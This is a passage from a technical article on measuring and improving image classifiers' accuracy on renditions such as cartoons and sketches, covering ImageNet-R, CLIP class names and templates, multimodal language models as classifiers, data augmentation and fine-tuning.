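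Large models can evidently handle some images that are probably unlike anything in their training data, so familiarity doesn't fully explain their robustness. But training on web images isn't clearly the cause either. A medium-sized vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored 47.1%, while a similar one pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%, although the two also divided images into patches of different sizes. LAION-C consists of distorted photographs and contains no renditions, so it can't replace ImageNet-R for testing how a model handles cartoons.

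### Checking a particular model

If a model's training data is public, a tester can estimate its share of renditions by labelling a random sample. With 1,000 images and a share of about 10%, the 95% margin of error is 1.9 percentage points. The tester should then multiply the share by the size of the collection to estimate the number of renditions, since even a small percentage of a billion images is a large number. Searching for near-duplicates of the test images is also worthwhile, but finding none rules out only that the test images themselves were in the training data; the model may still have trained on other renditions.

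If a model's training data is private, a tester could collect renditions published after its training ended. Those images can't have been in the training data, but thousands of other cartoons probably were, so the new set still doesn't rule out domain contamination. The tester can still report the score as accuracy on renditions, but shouldn't present it as evidence that the model generalises to unseen styles.

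Crabbé and colleagues looked for signs of robustness inside the model, which requires its weights but not its training data. They measured how unevenly a network's final features respond to an image. If the features $h_1, \ldots, h_d$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their *kurtosis* is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Features that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of about 3, and a few extremely large features push it far higher. Most of the robust CLIP models had values well above 3, while all the non-robust models were close to 3. A high value therefore suggests that a model is robust to the usual ImageNet shifts. A low value is less informative, because CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lost their extreme features but kept some of their robustness. Neither a high nor a low value shows whether a model was trained on renditions.

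Researchers studying generalisation from photographs to drawings can avoid the problem by choosing their own training data. The LAION-Natural images and the CLIP models trained on them are meant for public release, and the models provide a baseline trained on very few renditions. Beating this baseline on ImageNet-R with a new training method and the same images would be much better evidence of generalisation than a higher score from a model with unknown training data.

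## Testing models that classify by text: class names, class lists and free answers

CLIP's label set is the list of class names that the tester types, while a ResNet has 1,000 fixed classes, and a tester who wants fewer has to mask the rest. This makes CLIP easy to run on the 200 classes of ImageNet-R. It also makes it easy to compare CLIP's score with 200 possible answers to the score of a supervised network that had 1,000.

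### A list of names is a label set

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector $x$, and its text encoder turns the name of class $j$ into a vector $t_j$. As *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* explains, the logit of the class is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, multiplied by a constant $s$:

$$o_j = s \cdot \frac{x \cdot t_j}{\|x\|\,\|t_j\|}$$

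A ResNet's final layer does nearly the same calculation, but it uses weights $w_j$ learned from labelled images in place of $t_j$, which CLIP's text encoder computes from the class names.

The logit for "lighthouse" depends on the image and on the text "lighthouse", but not on the other names in the list. Entering only ImageNet-R's 200 names therefore gives the same logits, softmax probabilities and predictions as entering all 1,000 names and masking the logits of the other 800, as long as the 200 names are worded the same way.

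Suppose a zero-shot classifier produces exactly the same logits as Model A, the invented network that scored 30% with 1,000 classes and 50% with 200. A tester who gives the zero-shot classifier only the 200 class names will measure 50%. If the tester then runs Model A as downloaded, without masking the other 800 classes, it will score 30%. The zero-shot classifier will appear to be 20 points better at renditions, although the two models produce the same logits. The tester can avoid this error by masking Model A or by giving the zero-shot classifier all 1,000 names.

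Published scores show why the class list matters. InternVL's documentation gives zero-shot accuracies for InternVL-C of 83.2% on ImageNet, 95.5% on ImageNet-R and 73.9% on ImageNet-Sketch. A likely explanation for the 95.5% is that ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, chosen to be distinct, and that the model probably had only those 200 names to choose from. Drawings are unlikely to be easier for the model than photographs, since it scores lower on ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 classes, than on ImageNet.

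### Wording the names

The text encoder receives only the words that the tester types. If the tester typed "crane" for both of ImageNet's "crane" classes, the bird and the machine, the two classes would get identical vectors. Their logits would then be equal for every image, and the software would always break the tie in favour of the same class, so accuracy on the other class would be 0%. The OpenAI team found a similar problem in a dataset of pets, where "boxer" is a breed of dog but could just as well mean an athlete.

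A *prompt template* is a phrase with a gap for the class name, and it can supply some of the missing context. For the pets, the team used "a photo of a {label}, a type of pet." The general template "A photo of a {label}." improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points compared with the bare name, partly because CLIP learned from captions, which are rarely a single word. Using 80 templates instead of one added another 3.5 points. The team averaged the text vectors for each class:

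$$\bar{t}_j = \frac{1}{80}\sum_{i=1}^{80} t\big(\text{template}_i \text{ with name}_j\big)$$

For 1,000 classes this means encoding 80,000 phrases, but only once. After that, classifying an image takes no longer than with a single template.

Many of the 80 standard templates describe renditions, including "a sculpture of a", "a tattoo of a", "graffiti of a", "the origami" and "a rendition of the" (Pratt, 2023). Several of the same style words served as search terms for ImageNet-R's images. The smaller set of seven templates in OpenCLIP's *zero shot metadata*, the documentation of an open version of CLIP, includes one each for origami, art and video games. A tester who uses only "a photo of a lighthouse" gives CLIP less help with a tattoo of a lighthouse than one who uses the standard list.

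This help is legitimate, but it makes scores with different templates hard to compare. Fang and colleagues' experiments showed that prompts don't explain CLIP's robustness as a whole, but a gain of nearly five points on ImageNet is larger than many published differences between models. The wording also varies by dataset. *Prompts for Image Classification*, OpenAI's list, has separate names and templates for each of 26 datasets, and it gives some classes in a facial expression dataset more than one name. Trying several wordings and keeping the one that scores best on the test images amounts to tuning the model on the test set.

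### A classifier for each dataset's own classes

CLIP's flexibility helps most when a test's classes don't match ImageNet's. For example, YTBB-Robust, one of the two sets of video frames, has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks. Taori and colleagues counted an ImageNet network as correct if it answered "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver", the ImageNet classes that are kinds of people. Few people in YouTube videos look like any of these. With CLIP, the tester can use "person" as the class name.

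The OpenAI team measured how much this helps by testing CLIP on seven shifted datasets, first with ImageNet's class names and pooled predictions, then with a new classifier for each dataset, built from that dataset's own class names. The change raised average effective robustness by 5 points, but nearly all of the gain came from a few datasets. ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2 take their classes directly from ImageNet, so using their own names could add essentially nothing. ObjectNet gained 2.3 points. Since an average of 5 points over seven datasets is a total of about 35, the two video datasets together gained roughly 33 points, or about 16 each.

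The image encoder was the same in both tests, so CLIP didn't recognise people any better after the change. The gain shows how badly ImageNet's classes fit the video sets. In a comparison with supervised networks, the gain would count as robustness, although a ResNet with an output for "person" might have gained just as much. ImageNet-R doesn't have this problem, and the only choices are which templates to use and whether to give CLIP 200 class names or 1,000.

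### Asking a language model

A multimodal language model receives the class list as part of its input, along with the picture and the instructions, so any name on the list can affect any answer. Shortening the list changes the prompt and the model's behaviour, so it isn't equivalent to masking.

There is also the option of giving no list at all. Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, noted that most studies had assumed a fixed set of categories, although these models can answer a question like "What is the main object in the image?" Kisel and colleagues compared the two approaches, along with multiple choice, on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

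- In the *open-world* test, the model got no list, only a request for the most specific label that fits and a few examples, such as "blue morpho butterfly". A text encoder then turned the reply into a vector, and the class name with the nearest vector became the prediction.
- In the *multiple-choice* test, the model picked one of four options, A to D, one of which was correct.
- In the *closed-world* test, the prompt contained all 1,000 class names. A reply that didn't match one of them exactly, apart from capital letters, counted as wrong.

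The closed-world rule is harsh, because the models often ignored the instruction to stay on the list. Qwen3-VL, for instance, answered "American Cocker Spaniel" where the list had "Cocker Spaniel", and "street sign" where it had "traffic or street sign". Kisel and colleagues therefore added a variant in which the text encoder maps each *out-of-list answer* to the nearest name on the list. Here are the results on the original labels, for 31,250 photographs of 625 classes:

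| Model | Out-of-list answers | Closed-world | Closed-world with mapping | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

LLaVA-OneVision lost the most accuracy to exact matching. More than a quarter of its answers weren't on the list, so its closed-world accuracy could have been at most 73.2%. Mapping recovered 9.3 points, but accuracy was still 9.3 points lower than in the open-world test. The long list itself seems to have made the model worse at the task, since the rules for matching stray answers don't explain this remaining gap. GPT-4o did better with the list of 1,000 names than without it.

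Some out-of-list answers differ from a listed name only in wording. About 35% of GPT-4o's out-of-list answers were part of a listed name, and another 3% were OpenAI's names for ImageNet classes, which Kisel and colleagues had replaced with their own. In another 6%, GPT-4o declined to answer. The other 55% were different labels, which mapping often couldn't correct. Kisel and colleagues report that mapping corrected 34% of GPT-4o's out-of-list answers, but this includes photographs for which they accepted any answer. Without those photographs, the share is 23%.

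### How the scoring software affects the result

In an open-world test, the text encoder that matches replies to classes affects accuracy almost as much as the choice of model. Kisel and colleagues scored the same replies with three encoders, each with and without CLIP-style templates around the class names. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 68.7% for Qwen3-VL and from 63.9% to 70.9% for GPT-4o, and the templates raised it in every case.

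The open-world figures in the table are slightly optimistic, because the team chose the best encoder for each model using the same photographs that the scores are based on. Qwen3-VL does better without the class list when its best encoder is used. With Sentence-BERT, an older encoder, its open-world score is at most 60.4%, below the 63.9% it gets with the list. LLaVA-OneVision does better without the list whichever encoder is used.

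Kisel and colleagues attribute the low open-world scores in earlier studies entirely to poor matching, since some of those studies only checked whether the reply contained a class name. Their results support this for two of the models, but GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 still lost about five points without the list, even with the best encoder, so matching can't be the only cause. A free reply may be correct but too vague to identify one of 1,000 classes. For example, "terrier" correctly describes a Norwich terrier, but the word doesn't give an encoder enough information to determine which of ImageNet's terriers is in the picture.

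The format of the answer also affects accuracy. On a sample of 625 photographs, LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.6% when it answered with a class name and 7.7% when it had to give the class's number in the list. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only four points when it had to give numbers. A tester who asks for numbers to avoid the matching problem may instead measure how well the model looks up entries in a long list.

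Many testers send several images in one request to save money. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL were about equally accurate with one, five or ten images per request, but LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% to 27.2%. When all ten images in a request came from the same class, the models tended to repeat one label for the whole group. This inflated GPT-4o's accuracy from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%. A script that works through a dataset folder by folder produces such groups, so testers should shuffle the images first.

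### Why four choices inflate accuracy

Multiple choice avoids both long lists and matching, which makes it popular, but the scores depend heavily on the wrong options (the *distractors*). Kisel and colleagues compared random distractors with two harder kinds. One kind had names similar to the correct one, according to a language model called BERT. For the other, they used classes that EVA-02, a strong supervised network, tends to confuse with the correct class. The sample had one photograph from each of the 625 classes:

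| Model | Three random distractors | Three similar names | Three confusable classes | All 999 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 88.6% | 79.9% | 42.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 92.7% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 74.7% |

Kisel and colleagues report that accuracy drops by 10 to 15% when confusable distractors replace random ones, but the drop ranges from 9 points for GPT-4o to 19 for LLaVA-OneVision. Distractors with similar names are easier than confusable ones because similar names can belong to objects that aren't alike. For example, BERT's closest matches for "lens cap" were "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap".

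Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the inflation. Suppose a model ranks all 1,000 classes for an image and puts the correct one in position $r$. With three random distractors, it answers correctly if all three come from the $1000 - r$ classes ranked lower, which has a probability of about

$$\left(\frac{1000 - r}{999}\right)^3$$

If the correct class is in tenth place, this is 97%. In hundredth place, it is still 73%. A model that can tell that a picture shows some kind of dog, but has no idea which breed, will nearly always be right when the other options are an envelope, a castle and a goldfish. (Language models don't literally keep such a ranking, but the argument shows how little the test demands.)

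As a result, the models score almost the same when the distractors are random. The four models differ by at most 0.4 points in the first column and by up to 32 points in the last. GPT-4o's 99.6% includes 36 photographs for which annotators later decided that a single different class was correct. GPT-4o nearly always chose the original, wrong label for these, presumably because the three random options fitted even less well.

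Multiple choice is more useful when the wrong options are easily confused with the correct class, but scores remain well above those with the full class list. For renditions, the wrong options would need to include the classes that models tend to predict for drawings, such as "comic book".

### Corrected labels and the gap to supervised models

The tests used photographs from 625 classes because those were the classes Kisel and colleagues had relabelled. They left out most of the wild animals, which take an expert to identify, but kept the dog breeds. Annotators marked every ImageNet class they could find in each photograph. They were shown a model's top 20 predictions as a reminder of the options, which may have biased them towards the model's answers.

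They found one valid class in 57.8% of the photographs, several in 37.9% and none in 4.3%. In 9.5% of all the photographs, there were valid classes but the original label wasn't among them. Under the new labels, any valid class counts as correct, and if a photograph has none, any answer counts as correct. The next table shows how the scores changed, using the better protocol for each language model. SigLIP 2 is a zero-shot classifier similar to CLIP.

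| Model | Original labels | New labels | Gap to EVA-02, original | Gap to EVA-02, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | 47.9% | 53.0 | 42.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 70.6% | 28.1 | 19.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3% | 72.6% | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% | 21.4 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 84.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | – | – |

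The corrected labels removed 44% of the gap to EVA-02 for GPT-4o, and between 31% and 38% for LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. Accepting any answer on photographs without a valid class made little difference, since GPT-4o's remaining gap is 8.0 points when those photographs are excluded.

Supervised networks gained almost nothing, probably because they had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns along with its classes. On the 1,894 photographs with a single valid class that differs from the original label, EVA-02 was right on 26.8% and GPT-4o on 38.3%. But on the 16,177 photographs where the only valid class is the original label, EVA-02 scored 96.4% and GPT-4o 86.1%. Faulty labels can't explain this ten-point difference. Kisel and colleagues are right that faulty labels exaggerated the weakness of language models, but more than half of the gap remains after the correction.

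Expert labels changed the result more. For 159 photographs of weasels and their relatives, using an expert's labels raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.2% to 84.3% and EVA-02's from 73.6% to 80.5%. GPT-4o went from 9.4 points behind EVA-02 to 3.8 points ahead, but that lead is only six photographs, too few to establish that GPT-4o is better.

The new labels aren't perfect either. Kisel and colleagues had annotators recheck the photographs where the new labels disagreed with the original one, this time with GPT-4o's answer among the anonymous suggestions. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels, the annotators adopted its answer or added it to theirs about half the time. Seeing the suggestion may have swayed them, but some of GPT-4o's remaining errors are probably errors in the labels.

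On ImageNet-R, relabelling would probably help language models less, because graduate students had already removed images with a wrong or second label.

### Language models on renditions

In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) tested multimodal language models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Their prompt listed all possible classes, which means 1,000 names for ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch and presumably 200 for ImageNet-R. For comparison, they included Model Soups (a large vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet) and a zero-shot OpenCLIP model.

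| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups | 90.9% | 95.5% | 74.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 84.4% | 93.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 84.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 82.1% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% | 71.4% | 57.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 70.4% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5% | 66.3% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% |

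Stronger language models have since replaced all of these, so the table is mainly useful for what it shows about the test. Eight of the nine models scored higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, and all nine scored lower on ImageNet-Sketch. The higher ImageNet-R scores are probably due to its smaller set of classes, as with InternVL-C. A smaller set may help a language model in two ways, because it leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from and because a list of 200 names is easier to read than one of 1,000. Llama 3.2 scored 16 points higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, and either effect could explain the difference.

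The table therefore can't show how much accuracy these models lose on renditions in ImageNet-R. That would require their accuracy on photographs of the same 200 classes, with the same 200 names in the prompt. The sketches allow a fairer comparison because the class list is as long as the one for ImageNet. GPT-4o lost 10 points on them, OpenCLIP 11 and Model Soups 17. Llama 3.2 lost only 2, but its accuracy on ImageNet was already low, and it recognised fewer sketches than any other model except o4-mini.

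o4-mini's low scores may be partly due to the setup. Ramachandran and colleagues sent 100 images per request, and when they varied this number on 500 ImageNet photographs, o4-mini did much worse with larger batches. Two related models, o1 and o3, did better with larger ones. On samples of 1,000 images, o3 scored 87.2% on ImageNet-R and 69.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 86.2% and 66.1% for GPT-4o. With so few images, the one-point lead on ImageNet-R could easily be chance.

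In another recent test, on LAION-C, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro a much shorter list of 16 categories and explained what each one covers. For example, "cat" includes lions and cheetahs. They told the models to guess if unsure. The short list avoids the pooling that a network with 1,000 outputs needs, but the explanations give the language models information that the network doesn't get.

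Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) set language models a harder task in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Each image hides one of 16 abstract shapes in the layout of one of 11 background scenes, and an answer could match either the shape or the scene. GPT-4o named the hidden shape in 15.2% of the images, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%, even though they were prompted to look for it. A ResNet-50 trained on images that imitate the development of human eyesight reached 36.2%. These figures reflect both a preference for the shape over the scene and the ability to recognise the shape, so they can't be compared with ordinary accuracies on renditions.

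With free answers, the model may also name a rendition's medium instead of its subject. "Plush toy" is a good description of a plush elephant, but the nearest of ImageNet's 1,000 class names could well be "teddy bear". Asking what the picture depicts can prevent some of these errors. A tester can also save the replies and match them twice, once against all 1,000 names and once against ImageNet-R's 200. Because the replies stay the same, the second match works like a mask, and the difference between the two scores measures the effect of the shorter list.

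## Improving accuracy on renditions: augmentation, fine-tuning and test-time adaptation

Renditions often keep an object's shape but change its texture, and the tests with Stylized-ImageNet showed that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. Many methods for improving accuracy on renditions therefore make texture less useful during training. Other methods fine-tune a web-trained model and aim to preserve its existing accuracy on renditions, or adjust a trained model while it processes the test images.

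### Shape against texture

The team that made Stylized-ImageNet measured this reliance with *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. The images cover 16 broad categories. "Aeroplane" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer, and the score ignores everything else:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

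Lu and colleagues report that adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90. Neural networks usually score between 0.2 and 0.4. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.21, so it classifies by texture about four times out of five.

Shape bias is the fraction of shape answers among the answers that match either shape or texture, so it doesn't measure how often a network is right. A network that gives 200 shape answers and 800 texture answers to 1,000 images has a shape bias of 0.2, and so does one that gives 20 shape answers, 80 texture answers and 900 answers that match neither.

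If texture bias is what makes renditions hard, networks with a higher shape bias should recognise more of them. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* checked this on 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, none of them with data from outside ImageNet. Five of them show why the answer isn't simple:

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy |
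|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.2% | 36.2% |
| Newer general-purpose recipe from PyTorch's image library | 0.17 | 80.3% | 41.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix (explained below) | 0.52 | 75.8% | 46.8% |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 40.2% |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.72 | 54.5% | 34.8% |

The newer recipe raised accuracy on renditions by more than five points, even though it lowered shape bias slightly. Strong adversarial training more than tripled shape bias, and accuracy on renditions fell. The study concluded that no single bias it tested, including shape bias, could explain how well a network generalises.

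It did find a moderate correlation between shape bias and accuracy on unusual styles among the networks without adversarial training. But the correlation makes shape bias look more useful than it is, because the accuracy is an average over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet, and the networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet score about 91% on it thanks to that training.

Some evidence still supports the texture explanation, though. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet is 16 points less accurate than the ordinary one on photographs but four points more accurate on renditions, which is hard to explain unless ignoring texture helps. A network can also improve on renditions just by being better in general, as the newer recipe shows.

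### Training on a baby's view of the world

Lu and colleagues raised shape bias in a different way. Babies see blurry, low-contrast, nearly colourless images, and their sight improves over years, whereas networks get sharp images from the start. The team collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and altered the training images to follow the same course:

- *Sharpness.* They blurred each image. For an image $w$ pixels wide and visual acuity $x$ (where 1 is normal adult sight), the width of the blur simplifies to $\sigma = w/(750x)$. On a 224-pixel image this is 9 pixels at 20/600 vision, which is roughly a newborn's, and 0.3 pixels at 20/20.
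- *Contrast.* They split the image into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark and deleted the faintest ones. The threshold for deletion falls as the simulated child grows.
- *Colour.* They mixed the image with a grey copy of itself, using less grey over time.

In one version, each pass through the training data stands for two months, so 25 years take 150 passes. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34, while the version tuned for shape reached 0.90. A milder version reached 0.70 and was two points more accurate than the ordinary network on normal images.

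Most of the increase in shape bias came from contrast. In a separate comparison, contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone. Shuffling the stages gave a lower shape bias than showing them in order, so the benefit doesn't come only from the variety of images.

The same work gives another reason to distrust shape bias as a measure. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images identified only 14.3% of the abstract shapes hidden in scenes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 36.2% for the best of the new networks. Style-transfer training evidently teaches a network to ignore misleading texture but does little to help it assemble a shape from scattered parts.

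The main tests used cue-conflict images, hidden shapes, degraded images and adversarial attacks, none of which measures accuracy on cartoons or paintings. The method is promising for renditions, but it is unproven there because shape bias correlates only loosely with ImageNet-R accuracy.

### Three ways to distort a training image

*Data augmentation* means training on altered copies of the training images while keeping their labels. Nearly everyone crops and flips images, but style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment change them much more.

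For style transfer, the developer repaints the training photographs as in Stylized-ImageNet and trains on both the repainted and original images. A photograph of a lighthouse may take on the brushwork of a painting of a sunflower field, so texture is no longer a reliable clue to the label.

AugMix uses only simple operations, such as shifting the image, reducing its number of colour levels (posterising) or inverting its bright pixels (solarising):

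1. Make several copies of the image and put each through its own short, random chain of operations.
2. Blend the copies with random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1.
3. Blend the result with the original image, using a random share $m$ between 0 and 1.

If $c_i(x)$ is the copy of image $x$ from chain $i$, the training image is

$$x' = m\,x + (1 - m)\sum_i w_i\,c_i(x)$$

A long chain of operations can make an object unrecognisable, so AugMix blends the original image back in to limit this. It also adds a term to the training loss that penalises the network when its predictions for the original and the mixed versions differ.

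DeepAugment distorts a network instead of the image. Hendrycks and colleagues took two networks that turn one image into another, one built for compressing images and one for sharpening them. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Feed a photograph into one of the networks.
2. While the network processes it, damage the network at random, for example by setting some weights to zero, flipping their signs or transposing them.
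3. Save the distorted picture that comes out, with the photograph's label.
4. Repeat for all of ImageNet with both networks, and train on the two distorted copies together with the clean images.

The pictures stay recognisable but gain strange colours, smears and textures that nobody designed. The team also got useful distortions from untrained image-to-image networks with random weights, as long as each layer added only a limited change to its input.

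The results on ImageNet-R, as error rates, were these:

| Network | Error on photographs of the same classes | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-50 with speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| ResNet-50 with style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
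| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% |

Each of the three methods helped about as much as switching to a ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters. AugMix alone removed 5.0 points of error and DeepAugment alone 6.1. Together they removed 10.7, nearly the sum, so they seem to correct mostly different mistakes. Speckle noise, which randomly brightens and darkens individual pixels, removed only 1.8 points, so not every distortion will do. (Adversarial training narrowed the gap between photographs and renditions but made both scores worse.)

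These networks chose among only the 200 classes in the test, so the gains come from telling those classes apart better. They can't come from learning to avoid "comic book", because the mask had already removed that label. The gains could be larger or smaller with all 1,000 classes allowed.

### Since 2020

Those results date from 2020. In 2024, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* retested the augmented ResNet-50s and reproduced the ImageNet-R figures to within 0.1 points. Among the newer augmentation methods it tested, NoisyMix reached an accuracy of 45.8%, PRIME 42.2% and PixMix 40.3%. DeepAugment with AugMix was still the most accurate of all 48 networks, at 46.8%.

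So four years of work on augmentation had not raised the best ImageNet-R score in that collection of ResNet-50s. Larger or newer networks trained only on ImageNet did better. The best of these in the tests by Taori and colleagues, an EfficientNet trained with adversarial images as augmentation, scored 57.8%. The scores above 90% in the previous section come from models with web-scale training data. Adding renditions to such data raises accuracy more than any of these distortions do.

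### Do synthetic tests predict accuracy on renditions?

Synthetic test sets such as ImageNet-C are easy to make and control. If gains on them carried over to renditions, developers could tune their methods on artificial noise and blur and expect better results on paintings.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the gains carry over to natural shifts. AugMix and DeepAugment use none of ImageNet-C's corruptions, yet both improve accuracy on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The team presented this as clear evidence against the claim that robustness techniques can't help with natural shifts, a claim they attributed to an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper.

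Taori and colleagues responded by adding ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their testbed. Across models, effective robustness on ImageNet-R had a correlation of 0.35 with robustness to synthetic corruptions and 0.30 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Squaring these correlations, corruption robustness accounts for about 12% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNet-R, and adversarial robustness for about 9%.

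But the correlation for corruptions rose to 0.76, which accounts for 58% of the variation, among models that used a robustness technique other than adversarial training or extra data. This group includes models trained with augmentation. The overall correlation is probably low because it pools models that became robust for unrelated reasons. A network trained on a billion Instagram images may do well on cartoons because its training data included them, but that wouldn't necessarily help it with noise.

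DeepAugment with AugMix also passed the stricter test, giving a ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R and a larger ResNeXt-101 11.2 points. The same networks had almost no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.1 and +0.3 points) and none on ObjectNet.

The two teams' results are compatible. Hendrycks and colleagues refuted the claim that training on artificial distortions never improves accuracy on real renditions. But this doesn't mean a good ImageNet-C score can replace a test on renditions. In the 2024 retest, PixMix, NoisyMix, DeepAugment and PRIME all scored between 53% and 55.3% on ImageNet-C, but their ImageNet-R scores ranged from 40.3% to 45.8%. PRIME had the best ImageNet-C score of the four and was 3.6 points behind NoisyMix on ImageNet-R.

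The benefit also depends on the kind of natural shift. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in North America. The ordinary ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2% on new North American images to 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the error on French images only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Distorting textures helps when the test images have unfamiliar textures, but there is no obvious reason why it should help a network recognise French shops.

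### Fine-tuning a web-trained model

CLIP recognises many renditions without further training. Developers usually then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on labelled images for the task, often ImageNet's. This improves accuracy on photographs but can reduce accuracy on renditions.

The training loss depends only on the images in the fine-tuning set. If a change to the weights slightly improves the network's answers on photographs but ruins its answers on sketches, training will make that change, because the set contains almost no sketches to raise the loss.

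How much damage this does is harder to establish than it looks. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* reports the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP, in a version called ViT-B/16, without fine-tuning. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, report it for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 after fine-tuning on ImageNet:

| Test set | Classes | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
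| ImageNet | 1,000 | 66.7% | 85.3% | +18.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1,000 | 60.9% | 75.7% | +14.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | 46.1% | 50.9% | +4.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 47.9% | 47.3% | −0.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 74.0% | 65.9% | −8.1 |

Accuracy on renditions fell eight points after fine-tuning, while accuracy on sketches rose. The only two scores that fell were on the two sets with 200 classes. Zero-shot CLIP normally chooses among only the 200 relevant names on these sets, so if the fine-tuned network chose among all 1,000 classes, the larger label set may explain part of the drop.

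Fine-tuning improved accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 classes, but only by about a quarter as much as on ImageNet. The accuracy gap between photographs and sketches therefore widened by nearly 14 points.

### Averaging the weights

A simple way to keep more of the original model's robustness is to average its weights with those of the fine-tuned model. If $\theta_0$ stands for all the original weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, the new model has the weights

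$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. This method, known as WiSE-FT, needs no further training, and the result runs as fast as a single model.

It may seem odd that averaging millions of weights gives a working network. It wouldn't for two networks trained separately from scratch. But fine-tuning often changes the weights only a little, and for small changes a network's output $f$ responds almost linearly:

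$$f(x;\theta_\alpha) \approx (1 - \alpha)\,f(x;\theta_0) + \alpha\,f(x;\theta_1)$$

The averaged network therefore behaves roughly like an ensemble of the two networks. Suppose that, on a sketch of a lion, the original model scores "lion" three logits above "envelope", while the fine-tuned model scores "envelope" one logit above "lion". With $\alpha = 0.5$, the averaged network would score "lion" about one logit above "envelope".

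As Hwang and colleagues note, WiSE-FT needs a well-chosen $\alpha$, which the tester shouldn't pick by its score on ImageNet-R.

### When fine-tuning goes badly wrong

Hwang and colleagues studied the effects of fine-tuning a model on a small, specialised dataset. They used eight ImageNet variants, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and two sets of artificial cartoons and drawings made from ImageNet's validation photographs. For each variant, they fine-tuned a model on it and measured how the model's accuracy changed on the other seven. All the models had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so they had an output for each of its 1,000 classes.

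The table gives the average change in percentage points for ViT-B/16 models with different original training data:

| Method | ImageNet only | OpenAI's 400 million images | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | +1.3 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
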